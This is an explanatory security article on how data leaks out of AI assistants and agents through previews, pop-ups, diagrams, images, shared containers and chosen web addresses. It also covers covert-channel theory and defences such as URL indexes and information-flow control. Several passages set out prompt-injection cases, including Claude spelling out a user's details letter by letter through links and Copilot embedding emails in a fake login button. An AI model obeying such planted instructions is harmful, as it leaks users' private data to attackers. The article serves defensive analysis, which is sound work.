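Managed workspaces need more care because Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every connected app. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app post or change something only if they are confident that only people they trust can see any effect of it. Few administrators would think to count a link preview as an effect, even though the Slack connector showed that a post in a private channel can still cause a request to an attacker's server.

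The setting also leaves some things alone. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or stop users from sharing conversations.

### A pop-up outside the sandbox

According to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026), ChatGPT gained its HTML preview in February 2026, the same month OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's help page lists Canvas among the restricted features but does not mention the HTML preview.

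On 5 November 2026, the security firm Check Point disclosed that a page in this preview could get around Lockdown Mode. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Eli Smadja, the firm's head of research, attributes this to how the preview handled pop-up windows.

ChatGPT had added a check inside the previewed page that asked for the user's approval before a new window opened. But the browser's permissions for the sandbox allowed pop-ups and let their contents run outside the sandbox. Check Point found a way for the page to open a window without triggering ChatGPT's check, and the browser did not block it. The preview's restrictions, including those that Lockdown Mode relied on, did not apply in the new window.

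The check was in the wrong place because it ran inside the preview, where the preview's own code may be able to get around it. That code cannot change the permissions that the surrounding page has set for the frame. On 18 September, OpenAI told Check Point that it had fixed the problem by removing both pop-up permissions from the outer frame, and Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

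The most serious version affected the ChatGPT Classic desktop app, where the preview window opened without a click. An attacker could publish a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with user-written instructions, that sent the chat history to the attacker while the victim talked to it. The attack could also start from a malicious prompt or a shared chat.

Check Point demonstrated other uses of the pop-up that depended on fooling the victim. The window kept ChatGPT's icon and the attacker chose its title, so it could look like a software update or part of ChatGPT. The firm also showed that it could sign the user out and display a fake login page in the app's main window.

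Check Point's report describes no real attacks. Nobody has published how long the flaw existed, but it cannot have been much more than seven months, because the preview was new in February. Duggan advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as reducing risk, not as a guarantee, which matches OpenAI's wording. But the people who turn the setting on are those who would be harmed most by a leak, and they may have put more sensitive material into ChatGPT because it was on.

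### Code that reached the user's account

A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs published a different flaw involving the same preview. This flaw let code from the preview run as part of the ChatGPT site, using the victim's signed-in account, whereas the one Check Point found let a previewed page send data out.

*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes an attacker who creates a conversation containing a graph and an HTML preview, then shares it through ChatGPT's normal sharing feature. ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library into its main page to draw the graph. The library accepted messages from other frames without checking who sent them, so the preview could use it to place content in the main page, outside the sandbox.

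ChatGPT's Content Security Policy (CSP) still blocked the attacker's script. The researchers got past it by using an outside site that the policy trusted and that would return a script containing code they had supplied. Copilot's image allowlist had a similar weakness because it included Bing.

The attacker's code could then list the victim's conversations, read private ones and send their contents to an outside server. It could also take actions on ChatGPT as the victim. Willison (2026) notes in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that the stolen data could leave through an image request, as in the first chat window leaks. In the most reliable version, the victim opened the shared link and clicked the preview button. The researchers later got the preview to open automatically and reproduced this three times in a separate account.

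The attacker had ChatGPT write the preview in their own conversation, and the victim's browser ran it. Training a model to ignore hostile text would not have helped, because the victim never asked a model to read anything.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* ("ChatGPT could have leaked private chats through a single link", 2026) reports that Parameter notified OpenAI of the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison considered a bit cheap for such a serious flaw.

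The sandbox blocked the direct routes in both cases. A previewed page could not read the main ChatGPT page, and a direct request to an outside server triggered an approval prompt. To get around it, Check Point needed a permission that OpenAI had left too loose, and Parameter needed an unrelated feature that accepted messages from the preview. Without a sandbox, anyone who could write a web page could have taken over accounts through a shared chat.

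Sandboxes on a company's own servers have also had overlooked ways for data to get out. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported one in the environment where ChatGPT runs code for tasks such as data analysis. One of the ReLeak attacks sent data out of Copilot's code sandbox.

### Diagrams

A display feature can leak data even if the model doesn't write a program. Mermaid is a plain-text notation for diagrams, as Markdown is for formatting. The model writes that one box leads to another, and the app draws the boxes with an arrow between them.

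In June 2025, Rehberger found that the code editor Cursor would also load outside images inside these diagrams without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations in which a programmer asked Cursor to explain a source file containing hostile instructions. One leaked an access key from a configuration file, and the other leaked information Cursor had stored about the programmer. Rehberger adds that the diagram just appeared, so the user had no chance to notice a large amount of data leaving.

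He reported the flaw on 30 June. Cursor's developers had fixed it by 7 July and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. *CVE-2025-54132* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists all earlier versions as affected.

According to a second public record, published by GCVE (2025) on 3 October, researchers had found ways around that fix, and version 1.7 blocked those bypasses. The record gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10 and rates the attack as difficult to carry out but needing no action from the user.

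According to both records, a malicious model could also trigger the leak "at will", a possibility that most reports of this kind leave out. The GCVE record then contradicts this by describing prompt injection as necessary to exploit the flaw. The first statement is more accurate, because Cursor loaded the image whatever caused the model to write its address.

The Mermaid flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was milder because the data left through a link instead of an automatic image request. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) describes how the researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in an Excel spreadsheet. When a user asked Copilot to summarise it, Copilot collected recent emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button, with the emails' contents in the button's link. daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration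 Via Mermaid Diagrams*, a summary of Logue's own account, explains that nothing left until the user clicked the button.

According to Red Hot Cyber, Logue sent Microsoft the full report on 15 August 2025. By September, Microsoft had removed links and other interactive content from Copilot's diagrams, which fixed the flaw. Logue received no reward because Microsoft's bounty programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time.

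Developers have to work out what each new display feature can contact, then set a specific rule for its outgoing traffic. A CSP can restrict the images in a diagram, but it does not stop a user from following a link or a page from opening a new window. Microsoft removed links from diagrams, and OpenAI blocked pop-ups in previews.

Coding agents need further rules for their tools. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used agents and extracted data from four without any action or approval from the user.

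## How much information can get through

Developers can close some routes completely, for example by removing links from diagrams or blocking pop-ups in previews. Other routes have to stay open, because an assistant that can't open web pages or show pictures is much less useful, but developers can still limit how much data each request carries. OpenAI did this by banning altered addresses, so ChatGPT could only choose among ready-made pages.

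Engineers measure how much information a channel can carry in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The methods for finding and limiting hidden channels come largely from research in the 1970s and 1980s on programs that shared a computer.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The operating system can stop the service from reading anything the customer hasn't granted it. But the service needs some data to do its job, and it may pass that data to its owner. The customer usually sees no sign of such a leak, whereas wrong answers are themselves evidence that the service has failed. The confinement problem is how to prevent these leaks.

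The service can leak data in several ways. It can write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can hold a file open, which another program can detect by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a program running at the same time can detect the change in speed.

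Lampson classifies the files as *storage* and the bill as a *legitimate channel*, and reserves the term *covert channels* for things like the load on the computer, which nobody meant to carry information. Under this scheme, a web address is a legitimate channel. Like the bill, it has to reach an outsider for the service to work, and it can carry more information than the service needs. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce what it carried to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero would take much stronger measures.

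The strongest measure is total isolation, in which the service calls no other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative is *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into a channel. Lampson compares this to a purchase order, where the customer works out the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can refuse the job. For a covert channel, the operating system has to enforce the customer's terms, for example by slowing the service down to a set pace. Enforcement may take substantial resources, so Lampson suggests capping the channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage.

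Lampson's service leaks data on purpose, and later work also assumed a deliberate sender. In most of the cases described so far, a model clumsily follows a stranger's instructions, so the limits from that work overestimate how much the model would leak and are safe to rely on.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Later writers used "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did. The US Defense Department's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* applies the term to any channel a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, and divides them into two types. In a *storage channel*, one program writes something, directly or indirectly, that another program reads. In a *timing channel*, one program changes how quickly the computer responds to another, which gets information from the delay. Lampson's held-open file is a storage channel, and the load on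 the computer is a timing channel. Some researchers have since argued that a single channel can have features of both.

In 1983 the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a method for finding such channels before anyone uses them, the *shared resource matrix*. An analyst works through it roughly as follows:

1. List every property of the system that more than one program can affect or observe, such as whether a file is locked or how full a disk is.
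2. List every operation that programs can perform.
3. Draw up a table of properties against operations, and mark which operations can change each property and which can reveal it, including indirectly.
4. Look for any property that one program can change and another can observe, where the security policy forbids the first to send information to the second.

Each property found in the last step is a possible storage channel if the two programs can also coordinate their actions. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs some kind of clock. The method doesn't measure how much a channel can carry, and it can miss a channel if the analyst leaves a property off the list. Lampson had already identified such omissions as the main difficulty with storage, because an operating system maintains more kinds of storage than its designers tend to notice.

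### A shared store between ChatGPT accounts

In September 2026, Check Point disclosed a storage channel between separate ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments meant to keep each user's work separate. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) ("Security flaw discovered in ChatGPT"), these containers had no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal store shared across accounts. Each container could attach labels to an item in the store and read the labels already there, so accounts could use them to pass data to each other.

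The attacker first needed to plant an instruction in the victim's session. The attacker could then leave a task in the store, and the victim's session would carry it out with the victim's permissions and write back the result. In one test, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. The victim saw the usual answer, and the only clue was a caption beside it, which ChatGPT logged after reading the data. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point called this a "coerced insider" flaw because it depends on persuading the agent.

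eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* points out that the attacker needed neither a stolen password nor a server to receive the data. The data went from one ChatGPT account to another inside OpenAI's own systems, so an allowlist of outside sites would not have blocked it. Containers from two unrelated accounts could each read and change package labels, so a shared resource matrix could have caught the problem if someone had listed those labels as a property.

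OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had shut down the store. Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that both cases originated in the same shared service.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

OpenAI could remove that store, but some covert channels are part of how a computer works, and removing them would slow the computer down for everybody. The US government therefore had to decide how much leakage to allow in a secure system.

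The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the first version of the government's criteria for trusted computer systems to 15 August 1983. In December 1985, the Department of Defense (1985) adopted them, with a few changes, as the standard known as the Orange Book. Its guideline on covert channels gives three thresholds for a channel's maximum possible rate.

| Highest rate | Advice | Reason |
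|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that calls itself secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing such channels further could cost too much |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | Provide a way to audit use of the channel where possible | Auditing can reveal a serious leak without slowing the system |

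The second and third thresholds overlap. A channel that runs at half a bit per second is acceptable in most settings, but administrators should still be able to check whether anyone is using it.

The guideline bases the 100-bit threshold on the speed of equipment at the time, on the grounds that it seems wrong to call a system secure if data can escape as fast as an ordinary device normally prints or displays it. The threshold doesn't take the data's value into account. A channel at the "acceptable" limit of one bit per second could pass 86,400 bits in a day, which is nearly 11 kilobytes, or several pages of plain text.

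Rates per second are awkward for measuring leaks through automatic fetches, since a chat window may load three pictures at once and then nothing for an hour. It is more useful to work out how much data one request can carry and then count the requests.

### One choice among N requests

A single choice among N possible requests carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N.

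Someone who reads the server's log can learn only which of the N possible requests arrived. Two possible requests are enough to answer one yes-or-no question, four are enough for two, and eight for three, because each further question doubles the number of combinations of answers. *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, by Borders and Prakash, applies this to web browsing. A user who follows one of n links on a page leaks up to log₂ n bits to whoever sees the request.

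The recipient may learn less than the limit if they can already partly predict the answer. For example, the weather site has one page for Leeds and another for York. If visitors are equally likely to come from either city, a visit reveals one bit. If nine in ten come from Leeds, a visit reveals slightly under half a bit on average, because the site's owner could usually have guessed the city.

A developer can use the limit to audit a product. Suppose first that the model can write any address of up to 2,000 characters, a quarter of the minimum length that web software is advised to support. If each character can be any of 64, it carries 6 bits, so one request can carry up to 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or about 250 words of plain text.

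If the model can only choose among 36 fixed addresses, each choice carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Embrace The Red described such a case, with one existing page for each letter and digit. The restriction reduces the capacity of a request by a factor of more than 2,000, without anyone having to recognise an attack or a secret.

The developer should also count the option of making no request, because the recipient can notice that nothing arrived. This barely changes the result here, since log₂ 37 is also about 5.2. It matters more when the product allows only one address, because whether the request arrives can still reveal one bit.

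The limit grows slowly as the list of addresses gets longer. A thousand fixed addresses allow about 10 bits per choice, which is still 1,200 times less than the free address allows. OpenAI's public index of web pages is far larger than a thousand addresses, but someone who reads only one site's log sees only the requests to that site. The limit therefore depends on how many permitted addresses a given recipient can observe.

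To limit the total information leaked, the developer also has to limit the number of requests. If the order of requests is visible, their capacities add up, so ten choices among 36 addresses carry at most 52 bits. The number of requests is easy to forget in an audit, but a product with a very small limit per request can still leak a long message if the agent can keep making requests.

### What gets lost on the way

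Real channels usually carry less than the limit. Embrace The Red gives two reasons, both of which Rehberger had observed in 2023. One is caching, where a browser reuses a saved copy of something it has already fetched. If the model writes the same address twice, the browser may not send the second request, and the server's log then shows only one visit. The other reason is that requests may arrive out of order.

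If a browser requests four pages in sequence, each chosen from the same 36 addresses, there are about 1.7 million possible sequences, which can carry 20.7 bits. If the recipient can see which pages the browser requested, but not their order or any repeats, fewer than 67,000 outcomes remain, or about 16 bits. That is too few to identify every six-digit code, since there are a million codes and each outcome would match about 15 of them on average.

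Requests may also fail to arrive, and the model may make mistakes. In the Silent Egress experiment, for example, the model leaked less often when it had to send a secret in pieces.

None of this is a dependable defence, because a network that reorders requests now may later deliver them in order. Lampson similarly noted that the load on a shared computer is a very noisy signal, but that noise only slows the channel. Information can still get through reliably unless the sender has no effect on the system. A developer who wants to rely on caching should therefore enforce it in the software that fetches pages, as Embrace The Red proposes, rather than leave it to the browser.

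### Short secrets and large files

Whether a small capacity is safe depends on what data the model has. The table compares several kinds of data with the two limits above. It assumes that every request arrives and carries as much as it can, so the numbers are the minimum number of requests needed.

| What leaks | Information | Free addresses of 2,000 characters | Choices among 36 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
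| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Six-digit code | About 20 bits | 1 | 4 |
| 16-digit card number | About 53 bits | 1 | 11 |
| 128-bit access key | 128 bits | 1 | 25 |
| 3,000 characters of text, at 8 bits each | 24,000 bits | 2 | About 4,600 |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | About 670 million | About 1.5 trillion |

Restricting addresses makes a leak of the page of text much easier to notice. Someone reviewing an agent's activity might miss two requests to an unfamiliar site but would probably notice 4,600. The restriction protects the six-digit code much less. At the Orange Book's "acceptable" rate of one bit per second, the code would get through in 20 seconds. A channel slow enough to escape the audit requirement would need a little over three minutes, and such a code may still work by then, as noted in the discussion of SearchLeak.

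A single bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can be valuable too. A trader would pay a good deal to know whether a company intends to accept a takeover offer. Embrace The Red treats leaks of single bits as a remaining risk in some situations, even with OpenAI's newer checks in place.

A terabyte of model weights would take about 21 years to leak at one long request per second, so image tags and link previews are an unlikely route for stealing them. The data most exposed through automatic fetches is short, such as passwords, access keys, login codes, names and messages.

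These figures measure what passes through the channel, but the victim may lose much more. The short download links in the Copilot Cowork attack are one example, and access keys are another. If a 128-bit key opens the server where a company stores its weights, a thief who gets the key no longer needs the slow channel. An audit should therefore value any secret that gives access to something else as highly as the thing itself.

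### Measuring leaks in ordinary web traffic

The limits so far describe what a product could leak in theory. An investigator looking at recorded traffic has to separate the leak from a large amount of legitimate data. Borders and Prakash found that one computer sent over 1.3 megabytes of request data in 30 minutes on a social networking site, enough to hold about 195,000 credit card numbers.

Companies commonly use *data loss prevention* software, which searches outgoing traffic for known sensitive text such as card numbers. It can catch accidental leaks, but it cannot recognise data that somebody has encrypted or disguised. Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, instead measured the maximum amount of information the traffic could be leaking, whatever form the data took.

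Their method relies on the fact that most of a web request is predictable. A browser sends its version number every time, returns cookies that the server gave it, and requests pictures because a page told it to. Anyone who has seen the earlier traffic could have predicted these parts, so they tell the recipient nothing new about the user. The software works out what each request should contain and counts only the differences, plus the information in the user's choices and timing. Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, a patent application on the same work, gives these rules:

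| Part of the request | What counts as possible leakage |
|---|---|
| Standard details, such as the browser's version | All of it the first time, then only changes |
| Cookies | Nothing, if they match what the server set |
| Address that appeared as a link on an earlier page | 2 bits for the group of links it came from, plus log₂ N for the choice among N links in the group |
| Address that matches no known link | The same, plus the changes needed to turn the closest match into it |
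| Form | What the user entered; at most 1 bit for a tick box |
| Time of the request | 6 bits if it comes within three seconds of the last one, more after a longer gap |

Under these rules, almost all of the ShadowLeak URL would have counted, because the agent had added an employee's details to it. Each of ZombieAgent's pre-built URLs would have counted as only a few bits.

Applying the rule on timing also changes the result of the audit above. A choice among 36 addresses carries about 5.2 bits, but if the requests come close together, the timing of each may carry another 6 bits. With both included, the restriction reduces the capacity of a request by a factor of roughly 1,000, not 2,000. A company can reduce the amount of information carried by timing if it passes requests through a server that delays each one by a random amount of up to a second. Borders puts the reduction at 5 bits per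 request, although the intervals in the application imply about 4.

Borders tested the method on traffic from ten volunteers over 30 days, with 507,505 requests to 7,052 sites. The average request was 980 bytes. An earlier method that ignored expected header fields reduced this to 243 bytes, and the general compression program gzip reduced it to 132. The new method reduced it to 15.8 bytes, or 1.6% of the original.

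In a separate demonstration, Borders inserted a 100-kilobyte leak into a day's browsing, split into short bursts to make it look more like normal traffic. The leak was barely visible on a graph of all outgoing data but stood out once the software removed the predictable parts. Borders estimates that a leak that could once have gone unnoticed in a week of traffic would now have to be spread over a year.

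Much of the drop in the byte count came from running the scripts on web pages. The 2008 version of the software could read only the links written plainly in a page's code, and it counted an average of 73.3 bytes per request for a half-hour of webmail. The later version ran the scripts in a simulated browser, so it could predict the addresses they would build. For what appears to be the same session, it counted 7.8 bytes per request, even though this count included timing.

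The measurement still has several weaknesses:

- It cannot measure fully encrypted traffic unless the company decrypts it first, for example at a gateway that all connections pass through.
- It did not run browser plug-ins or the scripts that respond to a user's clicks, so it counted many innocent addresses as possible leaks.
- Cached pages and scripts may be missing from the recorded traffic, which makes later requests look less predictable than they were.
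- It processed requests at only 0.25 megabits per second on a laptop, too slow for watching a large network live.

Borders presents it mainly as a tool for investigating leaks after they happen. Detecting leaks as they happen would also require a threshold for raising an alarm, which the application leaves to further research.

Most of the errors make the measured figure too high, which is safer than making it too low but can mask a small leak. Across the ten volunteers, the unexplained data came to about 27 kilobytes per person per day. The average of 15.8 bytes per request is about 126 bits, enough for six login codes. The method could therefore expose the theft of a long document, but it could not distinguish a single stolen code from the traffic of ordinary news reading.

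## Checking addresses before they are fetched

Before an agent or chat window contacts an address, software can check the site, the exact address, or where the data in the address came from. In the umbrella example, the chat window is about to load a picture from a weather site, and the picture's address ends in "Leeds".

| What the software checks | In the umbrella example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
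| Site | Is the weather site on the list? | A permitted site may pass the data on |
| Exact address | Did this address exist before the conversation? | The choice of address can reveal data |
| Origin of the data | Is "Leeds" private, and may the site's owner know it? | The software has to label data correctly and follow it through the model |

A Content Security Policy (CSP) checks the site an address points to, and the attacks that went through Bing and Teams exploited the weakness of that check. Checking the exact address requires a record of known addresses. Tracking where the data came from usually requires rebuilding the agent.

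### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI introduced its first check, "url_safe", in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app checked with OpenAI's servers whether the image's address was safe. Willison (2023) called this "a half-baked solution" and expected attackers to get around it by hiding data in file names or in the server's name. Rehberger found ways around it and presented some of them at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2024. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped those attacks.

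OpenAI had not said how it decided which addresses were safe. In 2023, Rehberger guessed that ChatGPT might be looking them up in Bing's search index. On 28 January 2026, Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell of OpenAI explained that the company uses a web index for this, and Embrace The Red adds that the index is OpenAI's own. The method works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages and images. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
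2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch something automatically, software looks for the exact address in that record.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT fetches it without asking.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. ChatGPT then opens the address only if the user chooses to.

Embrace The Red adds that an address the user has typed into the chat also counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

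The method works because the crawler recorded the address beforehand, without seeing the conversation, so the model can't have added anything from the conversation to it. A weather site's public page for Leeds would pass, but the same address with the user's medical condition added to the end would not. This works whether an attacker deceived the model or the model made a mistake, and nobody has to recognise a secret or a hostile instruction.

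Spânu and Shadwell rejected a list of trusted sites as an incomplete defense. Many legitimate sites use redirects, so a link that starts on a trusted site may end on an attacker's. A strict list would also block much of the web and produce constant false alarms. Redirects are less of a problem for an exact-address check, because the model cannot add the user's data to the address that starts the redirect.

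In March 2026, OpenAI described the same defence, now called Safe Url, as a way to detect when ChatGPT would send a third party something it had learned in the conversation. The public index does this only indirectly, by identifying unfamiliar addresses, many of which contain nothing private. OpenAI also applies Safe Url to page visits and bookmarks in its web browser, Atlas.

The company's narrow guarantee is that the check should prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. Spânu and Shadwell say it does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that its instructions are harmless or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. The guarantee also covers only quiet leaks, because the data can still leave if the user approves the request.

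There is little outside evidence on how well address checks work in practice. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tested whether hostile content could make an agent reveal a secret it had been told to protect. It reports that the model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials when accessed through OpenAI's developer interface, but that the ChatGPT product leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they do not say which protection was responsible. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

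### What Rehberger made of it

Rehberger had waited nearly three years for a thorough fix, and he welcomed this one. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he called it "a significant improvement" that makes attacks more complicated, but said it does not solve every leak. It also does not prevent prompt injection, since it only restricts how data can leave.

Rehberger warns that data can still leak through the choice of which public address is fetched, the method ZombieAgent used. An attacker now needs pages that OpenAI's crawler has already found, but he points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 of them, enough for one per letter and digit. He described a version of this trick in 2023. According to his post, OpenAI acknowledges the trick in the technical paper accompanying its announcement, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

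He proposed briefly storing pages or refusing repeat visits. If each page stood for one letter, either measure would hide repeated letters from the attacker's log. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

The last risk he lists is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or may not use it. The original version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. A company could reduce this risk by sending every outgoing request through one shared service, so that a new feature gets the check without its developers having to add it.

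### Addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic uses a different test for the tool that lets Claude read web pages. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* says that Claude may fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in search results. Claude may not fetch an address that it composed itself or that came from code it ran.

This rule needs no index of the web, and it lets a user paste in a link that no crawler has seen. But an attacker can also put addresses into a conversation. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul exploited this in the Claude chat app, which let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages offered a link for each letter. The site told Claude that it had to identify its user by following the links one letter at a time. Each page contained the next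 set of links, so Claude spelled out the answer without composing an address.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay a reward. It then stopped Claude from following links found inside fetched pages.

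After that change, the two companies' rules are more similar than they look. Claude can still open search results, which come from an index of the public web, and addresses the user supplies. ChatGPT can open addresses from OpenAI's public index and addresses the user has typed. In both products, an attacker can no longer generate new addresses during an attack, though the choice of which existing pages to open can still reveal some information.

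Anthropic's guide warns of "residual risk" and advises against using the tool where Claude handles both untrusted text and sensitive data. Developers who use it anyway can restrict the permitted sites and cap the number of fetches. The guide says there is no default cap, so unless the developer sets one, the tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters but doesn't limit how many it fetches.

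### Warnings that users learn to dismiss

Some legitimate addresses, such as a link to a privately shared document or to somebody's parcel delivery, will never be in a public index because they are private. If the software refuses all such links, the assistant becomes less useful, and if it asks about each one, users see many warnings about harmless addresses.

OpenAI warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, with options to copy or open it. This is more informative than Antigravity's permission prompt, which hid the destination, but showing the address may not be enough. Microsoft notes that the stolen data may be encoded and placed in the path or server name, where an ordinary user would have trouble recognising it.

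People also stop reading warnings they see too often. Spânu and Shadwell give this as a reason to avoid strict site lists, and the same problem limits how often their own warning can appear. An attacker can make warnings even less effective by influencing what the user sees. Checkmarx found an attack it calls Lies-in-the-Loop, which gets past the human approval meant to stop agents from running harmful code.

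Approval works better where checking the content is already part of the task. Microsoft's example is Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email that the user must approve and send. Users have a reason to read an email before sending it, but no such reason to examine each of a long series of web addresses that an agent wants to open for a news summary.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose requiring approval only for riskier actions. An agent could read public data without approval, but would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files and stronger approval to send anything outside. This should reduce the number of prompts, but a developer could easily classify opening a web page as reading public data. Opening a page can also send data out, as ShadowLeak showed, so page visits still need their own check.

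OpenAI's other response to an unverified address is to tell the agent to look elsewhere, which avoids the problem because the user never has to decide. This works well for questions that many websites can answer, but less well when the user wants a particular page.

### Removing images or fetching them through a proxy

A chat window that loads no outside images doesn't need to check their addresses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists this as one of several defenses in Gemini, alongside training the model on hostile text, filtering for hostile instructions and asking the user to confirm certain actions. For links, Gemini uses Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. Because this checks the site's reputation, it is less likely to catch an address on a new site or on a respectable one that relays requests.

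Microsoft says that after blocking image leaks, it took similar steps against certain untrusted links. It also says that when such a flaw is reported, it fixes the flaw and looks for variants. Looking for variants is the right aim, but SearchLeak and ReLeak both got data out of Copilot through images in 2026.

Companies that want to keep showing images from other sites can fetch them through an image proxy. The proxy hides the user's IP address and browser details from the site that hosts the image, but if it requests the image's full web address, the site still receives any stolen data in that address.

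The same limit applies to page fetching. Some business customers have an agreement under which Anthropic does not retain their data. Anthropic's guide warns them that a website's publisher may still keep any data in the addresses Claude fetches from that site. The publisher can do this even though Anthropic's servers make the requests.

Archestra recommends a proxy that fetches only from permitted sites and removes the query string. Removing the query string is useful but would not be enough alone, because the path and the server's name can also carry data. Most of the protection therefore comes from limiting which sites the proxy can fetch from.

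A proxy could instead apply OpenAI's test and fetch only images whose exact addresses a crawler has already recorded. This would allow images from far more sites, while limiting an attacker to choosing among those already recorded.

### Following the data with CaMeL

Checking an address does not show whether the data in a request is private. *Information-flow control* is one way to determine this: the system labels data when it enters, passes the labels on to anything made from that data, and checks them before anything leaves. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, places recent work on AI agents in a tradition that goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

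CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, applies this idea to agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, one that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design using a request to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

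1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. It has not seen the notes.
2. Other software runs the program and retrieves the notes, which the privileged model still does not see.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
4. Before sending the summary, the software checks whether its policy allows this data to go to this recipient.

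Hostile instructions in the notes may spoil the summary, but they cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it before anyone opened the notes. The fourth step guards against a sound program sending data to the wrong person. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL attaches a capability to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy also used capabilities. Ordinary text in a model's input has none, but CaMeL supplies them by keeping the values outside the privileged model's input.

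Researchers test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contains an attacker's instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks and that using two models roughly doubles model calls, which makes the agent slower and more expensive.

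### FIDES and the cost of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's working version of the taint tracking that Lan and colleagues later recommended but did not build. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

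When the agent combines data, the result's label allows only the readers that every source allows. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES permits a transfer only if everyone who can see the data at its destination is allowed to read it. The agent could send the summary to Bob but not post it in a group chat that includes Dan. For a web request, the people who can see the data include the site's owner.

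A second policy blocks important actions if untrusted text could have influenced them. On its own, this policy would stop an agent from doing much after reading its first email, because everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces restricted data with a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the data itself. If the task depends on something in the hidden data, a separate model without tools can read it and answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer about whether any email contains a meeting request carries at most one bit of information, and a company can decide that this is safe enough to act on.

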